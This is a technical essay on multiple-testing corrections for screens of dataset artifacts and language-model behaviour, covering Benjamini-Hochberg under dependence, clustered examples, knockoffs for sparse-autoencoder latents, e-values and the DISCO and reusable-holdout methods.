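The original proof for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure required independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli extended the proof to a form of positive dependence. Roughly, a large test statistic for a feature without an association must never make large statistics less likely for the other features. For one-sided tests with normally distributed statistics, it is enough that the statistic of each feature without an association is not negatively correlated with any other feature's statistic.

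The proof does not cover two-sided tests, which a screen usually needs because a word may be unusually common or unusually rare with a label. For about twenty years, most statisticians who studied the question expected the procedure to work anyway, because it did in simulations. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) gives a counterexample in which the false discovery rate is above 1.04% when the target is 1%, with a proof found by the language model GPT-5.6 Pro. One hidden factor shifts the test statistics of the 96% of features without an association in one direction and those of the other 4% in the opposite direction.

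Lei (2026) showed in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* that the excess can be larger. With a target of 5%, the worst-case false discovery rate is at least 6.3% for two-sided tests and 8.1% for one-sided tests. The average increase is modest, but the share of discoveries that are false varies a lot. In the limit of Lei's two-sided construction, this share equals the target for most values of the hidden factor and reaches 100% for extreme ones.

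Correlation between genetic variants fades with distance along the chromosome, so most of the dependence in a genome is local. Shang and Guo (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure*, proved that if correlations between normally distributed statistics fade with distance, even quite slowly, the false discovery rate is at most a fixed multiple of the target, however many tests there are. The multiple is too large to be of much practical use. In their numerical examples with a 5% target and no real associations, it is about 15, which only guarantees a rate below roughly 75%. For fewer than about a million tests, the general bound of Benjamini and Yekutieli is tighter.

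A vocabulary has no order in which correlations fade like this. Words depend on each other through topic, syntax and shared templates. Football reports will contain "goal", "penalty" and "referee", and "neither" usually appears with "nor". If a program started 2,000 prompts with the same instruction, any words that occur only in that instruction would appear in exactly the same examples and have identical p-values. A shared topic affects thousands of features at once, so it is more like the hidden factors of Dobriban and Lei than like linkage between neighbouring variants.

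Duplicates also distort the number of findings. The Benjamini-Hochberg thresholds become more lenient as more features pass, so a template with 30 distinctive words allows one or two extra false findings among the other features. Geneticists usually count a cluster of neighbouring hits as one region. In an artifact screen, one can group features that occur in nearly the same examples and test each group once, preferably without using the labels to form the groups.

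### Examples that are not independent

All three procedures require every p-value to be valid. A standard test on a 2×2 table gives a valid p-value only if the examples are independent. When examples come in clusters, the p-values are usually too small. Even the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure cannot correct this, because it accounts for dependence between tests, not between examples.

Gardner and colleagues, for instance, counted each appearance of a word in SNLI separately, even if it appeared twice in the same sentence pair. Other datasets contain several questions about one document or several responses to one prompt. Examples also cluster by annotator. A worker who liked to write that people were sleeping could produce hundreds of contradictions with the word "sleeping", but these would be evidence of only one person's habit.

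The size of the error depends on the size of the clusters and the similarity of the examples within them. Suppose that the examples containing a word come in clusters of m, and that the labels of any two examples in the same cluster have correlation ρ. If each label has variance σ², the sum of the labels in a cluster has variance

mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The expression in square brackets is the design effect. It is 1 when the examples are independent. Otherwise, the researcher should divide the number of examples by the design effect and divide z by its square root. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 1,000 examples contain as much information as about 182 independent ones. A z of 5 falls to 5/√5.5, or about 2.1, and its p-value rises from about 0.0000006 to about 0.03. A word that had narrowly passed a Bonferroni correction for 28,000 tests would be barely significant even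 if it were the only word tested.

Clustering can also reduce random variation. Because each SNLI premise came with one hypothesis per label, ρ for any one label is −0.5 within a set of three, and the design effect is 1 + 2 × (−0.5) = 0. A word in the premise therefore occurs almost equally often with each label, and an ordinary test greatly overestimates the random variation.

Corpus linguists have measured how badly tests go wrong when they treat words as independent. Kilgarriff randomly split 820 long texts from the British National Corpus into two halves and compared the frequency of every word between them using a chi-squared test. If the words had been independent, his measure of the difference would have averaged 0.5. It averaged 18.76 for the ten most common words and 1.15 for the rarest group.

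Kilgarriff took this as evidence that null hypotheses about language are never true. But the division was random, so the two collections did not differ systematically. A better explanation is that the test treated each word as an independent draw, while the division assigned whole texts at random. Words are bursty, meaning that once a word appears in a text, it is likely to appear there again, so a few texts can greatly change its total.

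Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues (2016), in *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora*, argued for this explanation. One of their examples was the name "Matilda", which occurs 408 times in the corpus's fiction by men and 169 times in its fiction by women. A chi-squared test gave a p-value below 0.0001, but all 408 uses by men are in one text. When they compared frequencies per text instead, a t-test gave a p-value of 0.44 and a bootstrap test, which repeatedly resamples the texts, gave 0.78.

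They then split 400 texts randomly into two halves 500 times, testing 3,302 words each time. Because the halves differed only by chance, a valid test should give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chi-squared test failed this check for 57.6% of the words, and the log-likelihood ratio test, also common among linguists, failed for 65%. The three tests that treated texts as the independent units failed for only 3.6% to 4.8%, mostly rare words concentrated in a few texts. A stricter threshold would not fix the word-level tests, because they exaggerate the evidence more for some words than for others and so also rank the words incorrectly.

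### Document counts, block permutation and empirical nulls

The simplest remedy is to use one value per document, such as whether a word is present or how often it occurs per thousand words. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, did this when screening SAE latents, giving each survey answer a single list of the concepts it contained. But if many documents share a prompt or an author, that should be the unit instead. Ten thousand responses to 50 prompts may then amount to only 50 units, and a feature that appears in two of them can't be assessed. Lijffijt and colleagues found that even tests on whole texts became unreliable for words with 20 to 50 occurrences. The t-test and a rank-based test failed the study's check for nearly half of these words, and the bootstrap test did best.

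Permutation can handle dependence both between features and between examples, but only if the labels move in whole blocks. Shuffling labels among individual examples, as geneticists shuffle a trait among participants, preserves the relations between features but breaks up clusters in which most examples have the same label. The shuffled datasets therefore vary less than real ones would. In a block permutation, the ten labels that belong to one prompt move together to another prompt with ten examples. The most extreme result from each of many shuffled screens is then used to set a threshold for the family-wise error rate, as in genome scans. Duplicate features do not make this threshold stricter, because they reach their maximum together.

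Block permutation needs a reasonable number of blocks. With six blocks of equal size, three of them all positive and three all negative, there are only 20 ways to arrange the labels, and no p-value can be below 0.05. (Shuffling labels only within each source serves a different purpose, which is to remove source confounding.)

Carlson also used resampling, but controlled the probability of k or more false findings, where the researcher chooses k. This is less strict than controlling the family-wise error rate when k is above 1. Carlson preferred resampling to the Bonferroni and Benjamini-Yekutieli procedures because it measures the dependence in the data. The other two allow for the worst possible dependence, so they miss more real associations. The guarantee for resampling is only approximate in finite samples and requires independent texts.

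Efron proposed estimating the null distribution from the results of the screen. In theory, the z-values of features without an association follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If at least 90% of the features have no association, most of the z-values near zero belong to them, so researchers can check the theory against a histogram. Efron fitted a normal curve, called the empirical null, to the central peak of the histogram and used its mean and standard deviation, σ₀, in place of 0 and 1. If every feature in a screen had a design effect of 5.5, σ₀ would be about 2.3, and a z of 5 would again shrink to about 2.1. The researcher could make this correction without knowing what the clusters were.

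The choice of null can greatly change the number of discoveries. In one study of gene activity in breast cancer patients, the central peak was much wider than the theoretical null predicts. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with a target of 10% reported 107 genes using the theoretical null and none using the empirical null. In a study of HIV patients, the peak was narrower than predicted, with σ₀ at about 0.75, and switching to the empirical null raised the number of genes from 22 to 180.

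Efron found two reasons for such discrepancies that bear on artifact screens. In the breast cancer study, measurements from some patients were strongly correlated, so the 15 patients provided less information than 15 independent ones. Permuting individual patients gave a null distribution close to the theoretical one, so it did not reveal this problem. The second reason is that correlation between genes can make the whole collection of z-values wider or narrower than it should be, even if each z-value has the right distribution. This matters far out in the tails, where a σ₀ of 1.10 puts more than twice as many features without an association below −3 as the theoretical null predicts.

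An empirical null has disadvantages in a text screen. It applies one σ₀ to all features, although bursty words need a larger correction than evenly spread ones. Fitting separate curves to groups of words with similar frequency and burstiness would be better. An empirical null may also hide widespread artifacts. If contradictions tended to be longer than other hypotheses, much of the vocabulary would be slightly associated with contradiction, the central peak would widen, and these associations would look normal. The screen would then test whether a feature stands out from the typical feature, not whether it has an association. Also, σ₀ is an estimate, and Efron found that using it made the estimated error rates two or three times less precise near the cut-off.

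### Knockoffs

The procedures above usually take p-values from tests of one feature at a time. If "nobody" is associated with contradiction, any word that often appears in the same sentence as "nobody" will probably be associated with contradiction too, and the procedures will select both words. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan et al., 2018) introduced model-X knockoffs, which test whether a feature helps predict the label when all the other features are already known. The method compares each feature with an artificial copy, called a knockoff.

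1. The researcher models how the features occur together and uses this model to generate a knockoff of every feature, without looking at the labels. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged. A knockoff therefore has the same correlations with the other features as its original does, but it adds no information about the label.
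2. A prediction model then receives all the features and all the knockoffs together. Each gets an importance score, such as the absolute size of its coefficient.
3. For each feature, the researcher calculates W, the score of the original minus the score of the knockoff. If the feature does not help to predict the label, it is interchangeable with its knockoff, and W is as likely to be negative as positive.
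4. The researcher finds the smallest threshold t for which (1 + the number of features with W ≤ −t) / (the number with W ≥ t) is at most q, and reports the features with W ≥ t.

The last step works because useless features are equally likely to have a positive or negative W. If four features have a W of −t or less, there are probably about four useless features with a W of t or more. If 50 features in total have a W of t or more, the formula gives (1 + 4)/50, or 10%. Because of the added 1, the procedure with a 10% target reports either at least ten features or none.

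Model-X knockoffs require an accurate model of the features, the "X" in the name, but no assumption about how the label depends on them. This suits genetics, because researchers know a good deal about how inheritance makes variants occur together, and can learn more from the DNA of people whose traits they have not measured. Candès and colleagues applied the method to a British study comparing people with and without Crohn's disease, a bowel disease. They also ran simulations to test the method when the model of the features was wrong.

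Knockoffs should exclude a variant that is a hit only because of a neighbour, as long as the scan also measured that neighbour. But when two variants are almost identical, it is very hard to tell which one matters with any method. The same is true of two latents that respond to almost the same texts.

### Knockoffs for SAE latents

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to an autoencoder for Pythia-70M, a small language model. The data were 4,096 examples from SST-2, a dataset of film-review text labeled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation out of 32,768, generated a knockoff for each, and fitted a logistic regression to all 1,024. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, the procedure selected the 129 latents with a W of at least 0.158. By the formula above, at most 11 latents had a W of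 −0.158 or less.

This guarantee depends on how the features' distribution is modeled, and Enkhbayar used a multivariate normal. SAE activations are not close to normal. They are never negative in a standard autoencoder, and most latents are exactly zero on most texts. One of the ten highest-ranked latents was active on only 5% of the examples. A normally distributed knockoff of that latent would almost never be exactly zero and would often be negative, so swapping the two would noticeably change the distribution of the data. The 10% figure is therefore a target, and nobody has shown that the procedure achieved it.

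Nobody knows which latents are truly related to sentiment, so the study could not check its selection against ground truth. Enkhbayar offered two other kinds of evidence. First, the average W of the selected latents was 5.4 times the average absolute W of the rest. But selecting latents for their high W guarantees such a gap. If W were normally distributed noise, the top quarter would still average about twice the average absolute value of the rest, and noise with more extreme values would give a larger ratio. Second, the regression classified 77.4% of the examples correctly, but these were the examples used to fit it.

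A simulation would be more convincing. One could choose 50 latents, generate artificial labels that depend only on them, run the whole procedure, and compute the share of selected latents that are not among the 50. The average share over many repetitions would estimate the false discovery rate for activations like these. Repeating the procedure several times on the real labels, with new knockoffs each time, would also help, because the published list comes from a single random draw.

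Choosing the most active latents beforehand does not itself bias the result, since Enkhbayar did not use the labels to choose them, but it restricts the conclusions to 1.6% of the latents. This selection is most likely to miss rare latents, and some of the clearest artifacts, such as "nobody" in SNLI, are rare.

Enkhbayar concluded that about 25% of the latents carried real information about sentiment and that the other 75% were noise or spurious. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because a latent can also miss the threshold when its association is weak or when another latent carries the same information. The paper also describes the latents with the most negative W as misleading patterns. In knockoff theory, about half of all useless features are expected to have negative values, and these values have no special meaning.

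"Real" in the title means at most that a selected latent is associated with the SST-2 labels after accounting for the other 511 latents. The latent's description may still be inaccurate, and the language model may not use the latent to judge sentiment. Enkhbayar acknowledged that association does not imply causal importance. A latent that tracks an artifact of the dataset would also count as real, which is useful for someone looking for artifacts but not for someone studying how the model represents sentiment.

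Controlling the false discovery rate does not protect against confounding. Suppose that half of a set of reviews came from a website whose users mostly wrote positive reviews and often used exclamation marks, and the other half came from a website whose users did neither. Exclamation marks would be associated with positive labels even if the two were unrelated within each website. The null hypothesis of no association would be false, so reporting exclamation marks would count as a true discovery. A screen could therefore have a false discovery rate of zero even if it reported only differences between websites. Knockoffs would exclude exclamation marks only if the other features in the model were enough to identify the website.

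## Searches that generate their own hypotheses

The Bonferroni correction and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure both require the number of tests, N. In a screen of the SNLI vocabulary, N is the number of words, 28,000. N is harder to determine when a language model generates hypotheses from part of the dataset. The model may produce only ten, but it selects them because they seem to fit the examples it was given, and nobody knows how many others it would have produced from different examples.

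Suppose that no feature in a dataset has a real association with the label. An analyst uses a language model to search 1,000 features for the ten that differ most between the labels. By chance, their p-values will typically range from about 0.001 to 0.01. If the analyst tests these ten on the same examples and sets N to 10, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with a 5% target will usually report all of them. With N = 1,000 and independent tests, it would report nothing in 95% of such datasets.

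Learned features do not always cause this problem. If an autoencoder comes from an earlier project, its list of latents existed before anyone looked at the dataset. Carlson uses such an autoencoder to run one test for each of about 10,000 latents. After the tests, a language model describes the latents that passed, using examples from the dataset. A poor description can still misrepresent a real finding, so Carlson checks the descriptions on held-out texts. The number of tests becomes uncertain again if the analyst tries several autoencoders and reports the most interesting results, which is why Carlson suggests preregistering the choice of autoencoder.

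In a feature-label screen, the analyst can treat an autoencoder's latents as a fixed list even if the autoencoder was trained on the texts being screened. The training does not use the labels, so shuffling them would leave the list unchanged. This argument does not work for a feature-feature screen, because both features come from the texts that shaped the latents.

### Ranking pairs of latents

The feature-feature screen of Jiang and colleagues used an existing autoencoder that had learned from chat conversations. Its 61,521 latents with descriptions form about 1.9 billion pairs. For each pair, i and j, the screen calculated the normalised pointwise mutual information,

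NPMI(i, j) = ln[P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))] / (−ln P(i, j)),

where P(i) is the share of documents in which latent i is active and P(i, j) is the share in which both are active. The numerator is the ordinary pointwise mutual information that Gururangan and colleagues used for words and labels. Dividing by −ln P(i, j) puts the score on a scale from −1 to 1. It is 0 if the latents are independent and 1 if they always occur together. For example, if each latent is active in 2% of documents and both are active in 1%, the score is ln 25 / ln 100, or about 0.70.

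Jiang and colleagues also considered the larger of the two conditional probabilities, P(i | j) and P(j | i). This measure is easier to interpret but does not account for how common each latent is. A latent that is active in 95% of documents would score about 0.95 or more with most other latents, even if it had no association with them.

On real data, the search kept pairs of latents with an NPMI above 0.6 and a similarity between descriptions below 0.2, as measured by an embedding model. It excluded latents about only grammar or formatting, as well as pairs that mostly responded to the same or neighbouring tokens, since these are often two versions of one concept.

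Jiang and colleagues then tested whether the screen could find correlations they had planted. They had a language model write texts with three unusual combinations: Croatian with many emojis, baseball rules with slang, and conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. They added ten such texts to 990 from the Pile, a large collection of training texts for language models. The screen found pairs of latents that matched each combination. In a second test with 10,000 texts, they varied the share of planted texts from 0.1% to 1%. The proportion of selected pairs that matched the planted combination rose with this share.

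For comparison, they gave a language model the 10,000 texts in ten batches and asked for up to ten correlations per batch. The table shows how many batches led the model to find each planted correlation. The economic texts count twice because they combine the topic with both a tone and a political position.

| Planted correlation | 0.2% of texts | 0.5% of texts | 1% of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
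| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics and academic tone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Economics and conservatism | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The language model was clearly unreliable, but the comparison favoured the screen, because the model could suggest at most 100 correlations and the screen could return any number of pairs. Jiang and colleagues searched those pairs by keyword. For the Croatian texts, for instance, one description had to contain a word such as "Croatian" or "Slavic" and the other "emoji" or "emoticon". Someone who did not know which combinations to look for would have had to read the list, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes some manual effort. The effort can be worthwhile, though. In the training data of the language model Tulu 3, the screen found a link that the language-model baseline missed, between mathematical prompts and a stock phrase.

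A planted correlation shows whether a screen can find something real, but not how many of its other findings are due to chance. Jiang and colleagues partly addressed this by checking selected pairs from 5,000 internet comments and 5,000 Pile texts. A language model wrote new descriptions of the latents and judged whether each concept was present in each of 1,000 sampled texts. The NPMI from these judgements was generally higher for the screen's pairs than for pairs the model itself suggested. One suggested pair was criticism of media bias and discussion of Russian interference in elections, but the model found no comment containing both.

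However, the 1,000 texts came from the 5,000 that the screen had already searched. If two concepts happened to occur together in a few of those texts, the judge would find them together again. The check is therefore evidence that the descriptions fit the latents, but not that the correlations would appear in new texts.

### Chance pairs among rare latents

The danger of chance pairs is greatest for rare latents. Suppose 1,000 latents are each active in one document, chosen at random from 1,000. They form 499,500 pairs, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance that both latents are active in the same document, so about 500 pairs will coincide by chance. For each of these 500 pairs, P(i), P(j) and P(i, j) are all 0.001, so the NPMI is ln 1,000 / ln 1,000 = 1, the highest possible score.

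Jiang and colleagues describe their main screen without giving a minimum number of documents per latent or an error rate. In a later comparison of OpenAI models, they required each latent to be active in more than 1% of documents. The next table shows how much such a minimum helps in the example with 1,000 unrelated latents and 1,000 documents.

| Documents in which each latent is active | Shared documents needed for an NPMI above 0.6 | Pairs expected by chance |
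|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 500 |
| 2 | 1 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 1 | 4,500 |
| 5 | 2 | 100 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.5 |

Latents active in two or three documents produce more high scores by chance than latents active in only one, because sharing a single document is still enough for a high score and there are more opportunities to share one. With ten documents per latent, such scores almost disappear among 1,000 latents. But if all 61,521 latents were active in ten documents each, nearly 2,000 pairs would still exceed 0.6 by chance.

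Two latents that coincide by chance are usually unrelated, so they pass the filter for dissimilar descriptions. The filter also removes many real associations between related concepts, so it can increase the share of chance findings among the remaining pairs.

Real documents also make the problem worse than random placement would. If one unusual document activates 50 latents that are active nowhere else, those latents form 1,225 pairs with perfect scores.

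A p-value for each pair would distinguish these cases. If two latents are active in the same k of n documents, the p-value is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose k documents from n. For 1,000 documents, it is 0.001 when k is 1 and about 4 × 10⁻²⁴ when k is 10, although the NPMI is 1 in both cases. A Bonferroni correction for 1.9 billion pairs at the 0.05 level requires a p-value of 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹ or less. With 1,000 documents, latents that always occur together meet this threshold only if they share at least four documents.

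An analyst can therefore discard every latent that is active in fewer than four documents without losing any possible finding. This does not bias the remaining tests, because a latent's frequency gives no information about which other latents it occurs with. Discarding these latents also reduces N, which loosens the threshold for the remaining pairs.

### Hypotheses written by a language model

A language model can suggest features that are not on any list. D5, an early system of this kind, takes two collections of texts and a goal, and describes the differences between the collections that matter for the goal. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023), Zhong, Zhang and colleagues applied it to 675 problems, some of which were about dataset artifacts. In one of those, D5 compared individual questions from pairs labelled as paraphrases with individual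 questions from other pairs. Nobody can tell from one question whether it paraphrases another, so a difference between the two collections could reveal an artifact.

D5 used half of each collection for exploration and kept the other half for validation. GPT-3 read samples from the exploration half and proposed 60 hypotheses, for example, that reviews of one airline "mention lack of legroom" more often than reviews of another. A smaller language model judged whether each hypothesis was true of each text in the exploration half, and the system kept hypotheses with a p-value of 0.001 or less. It then repeated the process to find features that were more common in the second collection. Across all the problems, it produced 3,296 discoveries.

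These p-values came from the same half of the data that had suggested the hypotheses, and they relied on a language model's judgement. A proper test required people to read texts from the validation half, which was too expensive to do for every discovery. Zhong and colleagues therefore chose 21 discoveries by hand, looking for ones that were relevant, represented typical uses, did not require expert knowledge and were likely to get a small p-value from fewer than 200 texts. Crowdworkers judged the texts for about $1,500 in total, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with a 10% target kept 13 of the 21.

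The 10% guarantee covers only these 21 hypotheses, not the other 3,275 discoveries. Choosing the 21 by hand did not invalidate the guarantee, as long as the choice relied on the exploration half, because the validation texts were new. Their pass rate of 13/21, or 62%, can't be extended to the other discoveries, because Zhong and colleagues chose the hypotheses that seemed likely to pass.

All five of the discoveries described in detail became weaker in validation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference in complaints about legroom fell from 0.38, as scored by the language model on the exploration half, to 0.16, as scored by crowdworkers on the validation half. For a hypothesis about informal language, the difference fell from 0.24 to 0.08. Selection explains some of this, because hypotheses that pass a strict test tend to have benefited from luck. The language model also disagreed with people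 about which texts fitted a description, and its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.71 with the crowdworkers' scores.

Language models also tend to repeat themselves. In one comparison of reviews, D5 reported complaints about rude staff twice, in slightly different words. Repetition inflates the number of discoveries, as duplicate latents do in a fixed list.

Rajiv Movva, Kenny Peng and others published HypotheSAEs in 2025. Peng and colleagues describe it as a method for finding concepts that predict a target variable, such as how many people click on a headline or which party a speaker in the US Congress belongs to. The candidates are learned features, called latents, and a language model turns the predictive ones into readable hypotheses.

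Held-out data can reduce the number of tests an analyst must correct for. If the analyst uses half of the data to choose 20 latents from several thousand, and the other half to test the descriptions of those latents, the correction only has to cover 20 tests. The analyst should test the descriptions, not just the latents, because people will act on the descriptions.

Splitting the data weakens the evidence for each association. An association with an expected z of 4.5 in the full data has an expected z of only about 3.2 in each half. A Bonferroni correction at the 0.05 level requires a z of about 4.8 for 28,000 tests and 3.0 for 20 tests. This association would therefore probably fail in the full data but could pass in the second half. However, it would first have to rank among the 20 strongest in the first half, against thousands of chance associations.

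### E-values

D5 tested each of its 21 selected hypotheses once on new data. A more flexible search would collect more data on promising hypotheses and drop the others, but ordinary p-values are not valid for this kind of search. If someone recalculates a p-value after every batch of data and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05, the chance of a false finding is well above 5% and grows with the number of batches.

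E-values avoid this problem. An e-value is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. It is like the payout from a $1 bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, a gambler who stakes all the winnings on each new batch, and stops whenever they like, still expects to end up with at most $1 and has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the null hypothesis is false, the money can grow quickly.

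Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, converted p-values to e-values using the formula

E = κp^(κ−1),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher chooses in advance. If the null hypothesis is true and p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of E is exactly 1. With κ = 0.5, the formula becomes E = 1/(2√p). A p-value of 0.05 then gives an e-value of 2.24, a p-value of 0.01 gives 5, and a p-value of 0.5 gives 0.71.

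E-values from several batches can be combined by multiplying them. Three batches with p-values of 0.05 give a product of 2.24³, or about 11.2. A batch with a p-value above 0.25 lowers the product. However, converting a single p-value to an e-value loses some of the evidence. With this formula, a p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of only 5, rather than its reciprocal, 100.

### The e-BH procedure

The e-BH procedure is a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for e-values. The researcher chooses a target false discovery rate, α, and a maximum number of tests, K, before the search begins. The procedure sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the last rank, k, at which the e-value is at least K/(αk). It then reports the hypotheses with the k largest e-values.

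Consider a search that ends with e-values of 120, 60, 40 and 5 and has a target rate of 0.1.

| Rank | E-value | Threshold for a maximum of 10 tests | Threshold for a maximum of 20 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 | 100 |
| 3 | 40 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| 4 | 5 | 25 | 50 |

The procedure reports the first three hypotheses if the researcher allowed for 10 tests, but none if the researcher allowed for 20. The evidence is the same in both cases, and the search tested only four hypotheses.

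e-BH controls the false discovery rate at level α. To see why, suppose it reports R of the K hypotheses tested. Each reported hypothesis has an e-value E of at least K/(αR), so 1/R is at most αE/K. The share of false findings is the sum of 1/R over the false findings, so it is at most α/K times the sum of the e-values for all the true null hypotheses. There are at most K true nulls, and each of their e-values has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected share of false findings is at most α.

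This argument works for any dependence between the tests, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. The ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure has no guarantee that general. The argument does, however, require K to be fixed. Suppose an agent stops proposing hypotheses as soon as one gets a large e-value by luck. If K were the number of hypotheses tested, it would be small in exactly those searches where a false hypothesis had a large e-value, and the threshold would be too low.

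### DISCO

Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed DISCO, a method that can use the number of hypotheses actually tested. It looks for patterns in the behaviour of a generative model rather than in a dataset. For example, it might test the hypothesis that a model writes longer recipes for a certain dish in French than in English.

1. A language model, the discovery agent, either chooses an earlier hypothesis to test again or writes a new one. It fixes the statistical test for a new hypothesis before collecting any data.
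2. The program sends a batch of new queries to the target model. For most tasks, a batch contained 20 or 30 queries.
3. The program tests the hypothesis on the responses, converts the p-value to an e-value, and multiplies this by the e-values from earlier batches.
4. It stops testing a hypothesis when the product reaches 50 or falls below 0.99, or after three batches.
5. When the query budget runs out, the program applies e-BH to all the hypotheses, with K equal to the number tested and an adjusted target rate.

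In the standard version, the agent chooses what to test next without seeing the responses or the exact e-values. It sees only whether the evidence for each earlier hypothesis is weak, moderate or strong. This limits how the number of tests can depend on the evidence. A lucky e-value can change what the agent does only if it moves a hypothesis into a different category, so Madras and colleagues could calculate how much the remaining dependence matters.

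The bound on the false discovery rate has the form αε + δ, where ε depends on the average e-value of true null hypotheses whose e-values stay below 50, and δ limits the probability that any true null hypothesis has an e-value of 50 or more. DISCO adjusts α, the target rate for e-BH, to account for ε. In the experiments, δ averaged about 0.03. The 10% guarantee therefore applied on the condition that no true null hypothesis had an e-value of 50 or more, which had a probability of about 97% or more. Without this condition, the bound would be about 13%.

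Madras and colleagues used five tasks, two with text and three with images. In the text tasks, the agent had to find dishes for which a model wrote longer recipes in one language, and topics on which a model avoided hedging words such as "perhaps". In the image tasks, it looked for prompts that affected the colour of cats, prompts that affected whether people appeared right-handed, and patterns that a model could or could not reflect accurately. One confirmed finding was that prompts for gentle cats produced more orange cats than prompts for aggressive ones.

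Five simpler methods, compared with DISCO, did no statistical testing. They ranged from asking the target model to describe its own behaviour to having an agent plan queries and log the results. Each had an estimated false discovery rate of about 0.4 or more, averaged across tasks. Rates were lower in some individual settings. For example, a method that adapted its queries to earlier responses had a rate of 0.08 on the recipe task when a Claude model was the discovery agent.

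Madras and colleagues then gave each simple method half the budget to propose hypotheses and used the other half to test them with e-BH. The average false discovery rate fell to around the 10% target, but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average. Some rates remained too high, such as the estimated 0.29 on the handedness task when the target model described its own behaviour. Madras and colleagues suggest that some hypotheses were too vague to test properly.

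The table compares the simple method that did best on the text tasks with three methods that test hypotheses in batches. One of the three uses e-BH with the maximum possible number of tests. Another reports any hypothesis whose e-value reaches 10, without correcting for the number of tests.

| Method | True discoveries per run, text tasks | Estimated false discovery rate, text tasks | True discoveries per run, image tasks | Estimated false discovery rate, image tasks |
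|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with a log | 4.0 | 0.27 | 3.5 | 0.53 |
| Agent with a log, then e-BH | 3.0 | 0.02 | 2.4 | 0.10 |
| Batches, e-BH with the maximum number of tests | 4.4 | 0.01 | 4.1 | 0.00 |
| Batches, no correction | 7.9 | 0.01 | 5.9 | 0.01 |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 0.00 | 6.9 | 0.01 |

DISCO made over 60% more true discoveries by using the actual number of tests than the method that allowed for the maximum number. The uncorrected method also did surprisingly well, probably because many of the agents' hypotheses were true, which left few opportunities for false findings. In a simulation where true patterns were rare, the uncorrected method exceeded its target error rate, while DISCO did not. A screen for artifacts may resemble either case, depending on how often the agent's hypotheses are true.

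### Estimating the false discovery rate with new queries

Nobody has a complete list of a model's true behaviours, so Madras and colleagues had to estimate the false discovery rates. They retested each discovery with 100 new queries. A true null hypothesis is as likely to get a p-value above 0.5 as below it, whereas a real pattern usually gets a small one. They could therefore estimate the number of false discoveries by doubling the number with p-values above 0.5. If a method made 20 discoveries and three had p-values above 0.5, the estimate would be six false discoveries, or 30%.

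They also tried a simpler estimate, which counts every discovery with a p-value above 0.05 as false. This misclassifies real patterns that are too weak to detect with 100 queries. For the method with a rate of 0.08 on the recipe task, the simpler estimate was 0.23. The two estimates mostly agreed on average.

Both estimates depend on the agent that runs the new queries. The language model that made the discoveries also wrote the queries for checking them, so if it interpreted a hypothesis too narrowly the first time, it would probably do so again. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern may not hold for prompts written differently.

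### Reusing a fixed dataset

DISCO can always get more data by sending more queries. A fixed dataset has a limited number of examples, and testing new ideas on the same held-out ones gradually makes them less useful.

Suppose a held-out set contains 1,000 examples with two equally common labels, and an agent tests 101 yes-or-no features that are unrelated to the label. Each feature will match the label in about 50% of the examples, usually within a percentage point or two. The agent notes which label each feature occurs with slightly more often, then proposes a rule that takes a majority vote of all 101. This rule will get about 60% of the labels right on the same held-out set, but would get only 50% right on new data. Its z-score on the held-out set is about 6.3, high enough to pass a Bonferroni correction for 100 million tests. The agent ran only 102 tests, but it used the results of the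 first 101 to design the last one.

The simplest solution is to make the agent submit a complete list of hypotheses before it sees any held-out results. The number of tests is then the length of the list, and the usual multiple-testing procedures apply. But this prevents the agent from using the results of earlier tests to choose better hypotheses.

The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015, gives the analyst some feedback from held-out data. The analyst can explore a training set freely, but a program controls access to the held-out set. When the analyst asks about a quantity, such as the accuracy of a rule, the program calculates it on both sets. If the two values are close, it returns the training value, which the analyst already knew. If they differ by more than a set tolerance, it returns the held-out value with random noise added. The comparison also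 includes noise, so the answers reveal very little about individual held-out examples. The program stops answering after it finds a fixed number of differences above the tolerance.

In the example with 101 features, the program would nearly always return the training value for a single feature, because the training and held-out values would be close. The agent would therefore build its majority vote from patterns in the training set. The vote would be about 60% accurate on that set and about 50% accurate on the held-out set. This difference would probably exceed the tolerance, and the program's output would show that the vote was useless.

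The reusable holdout can answer a very large number of questions, because the required size of the held-out set grows only with the logarithm of that number. It is less useful for finding weak artifacts. With 1,000 held-out examples, the tolerance would have to be several percentage points, so the program could not reliably tell whether 52.6% or 50% of the reviews containing a word are positive. The reusable holdout also estimates individual quantities, and does not by itself control the false discovery rate for a list of findings.

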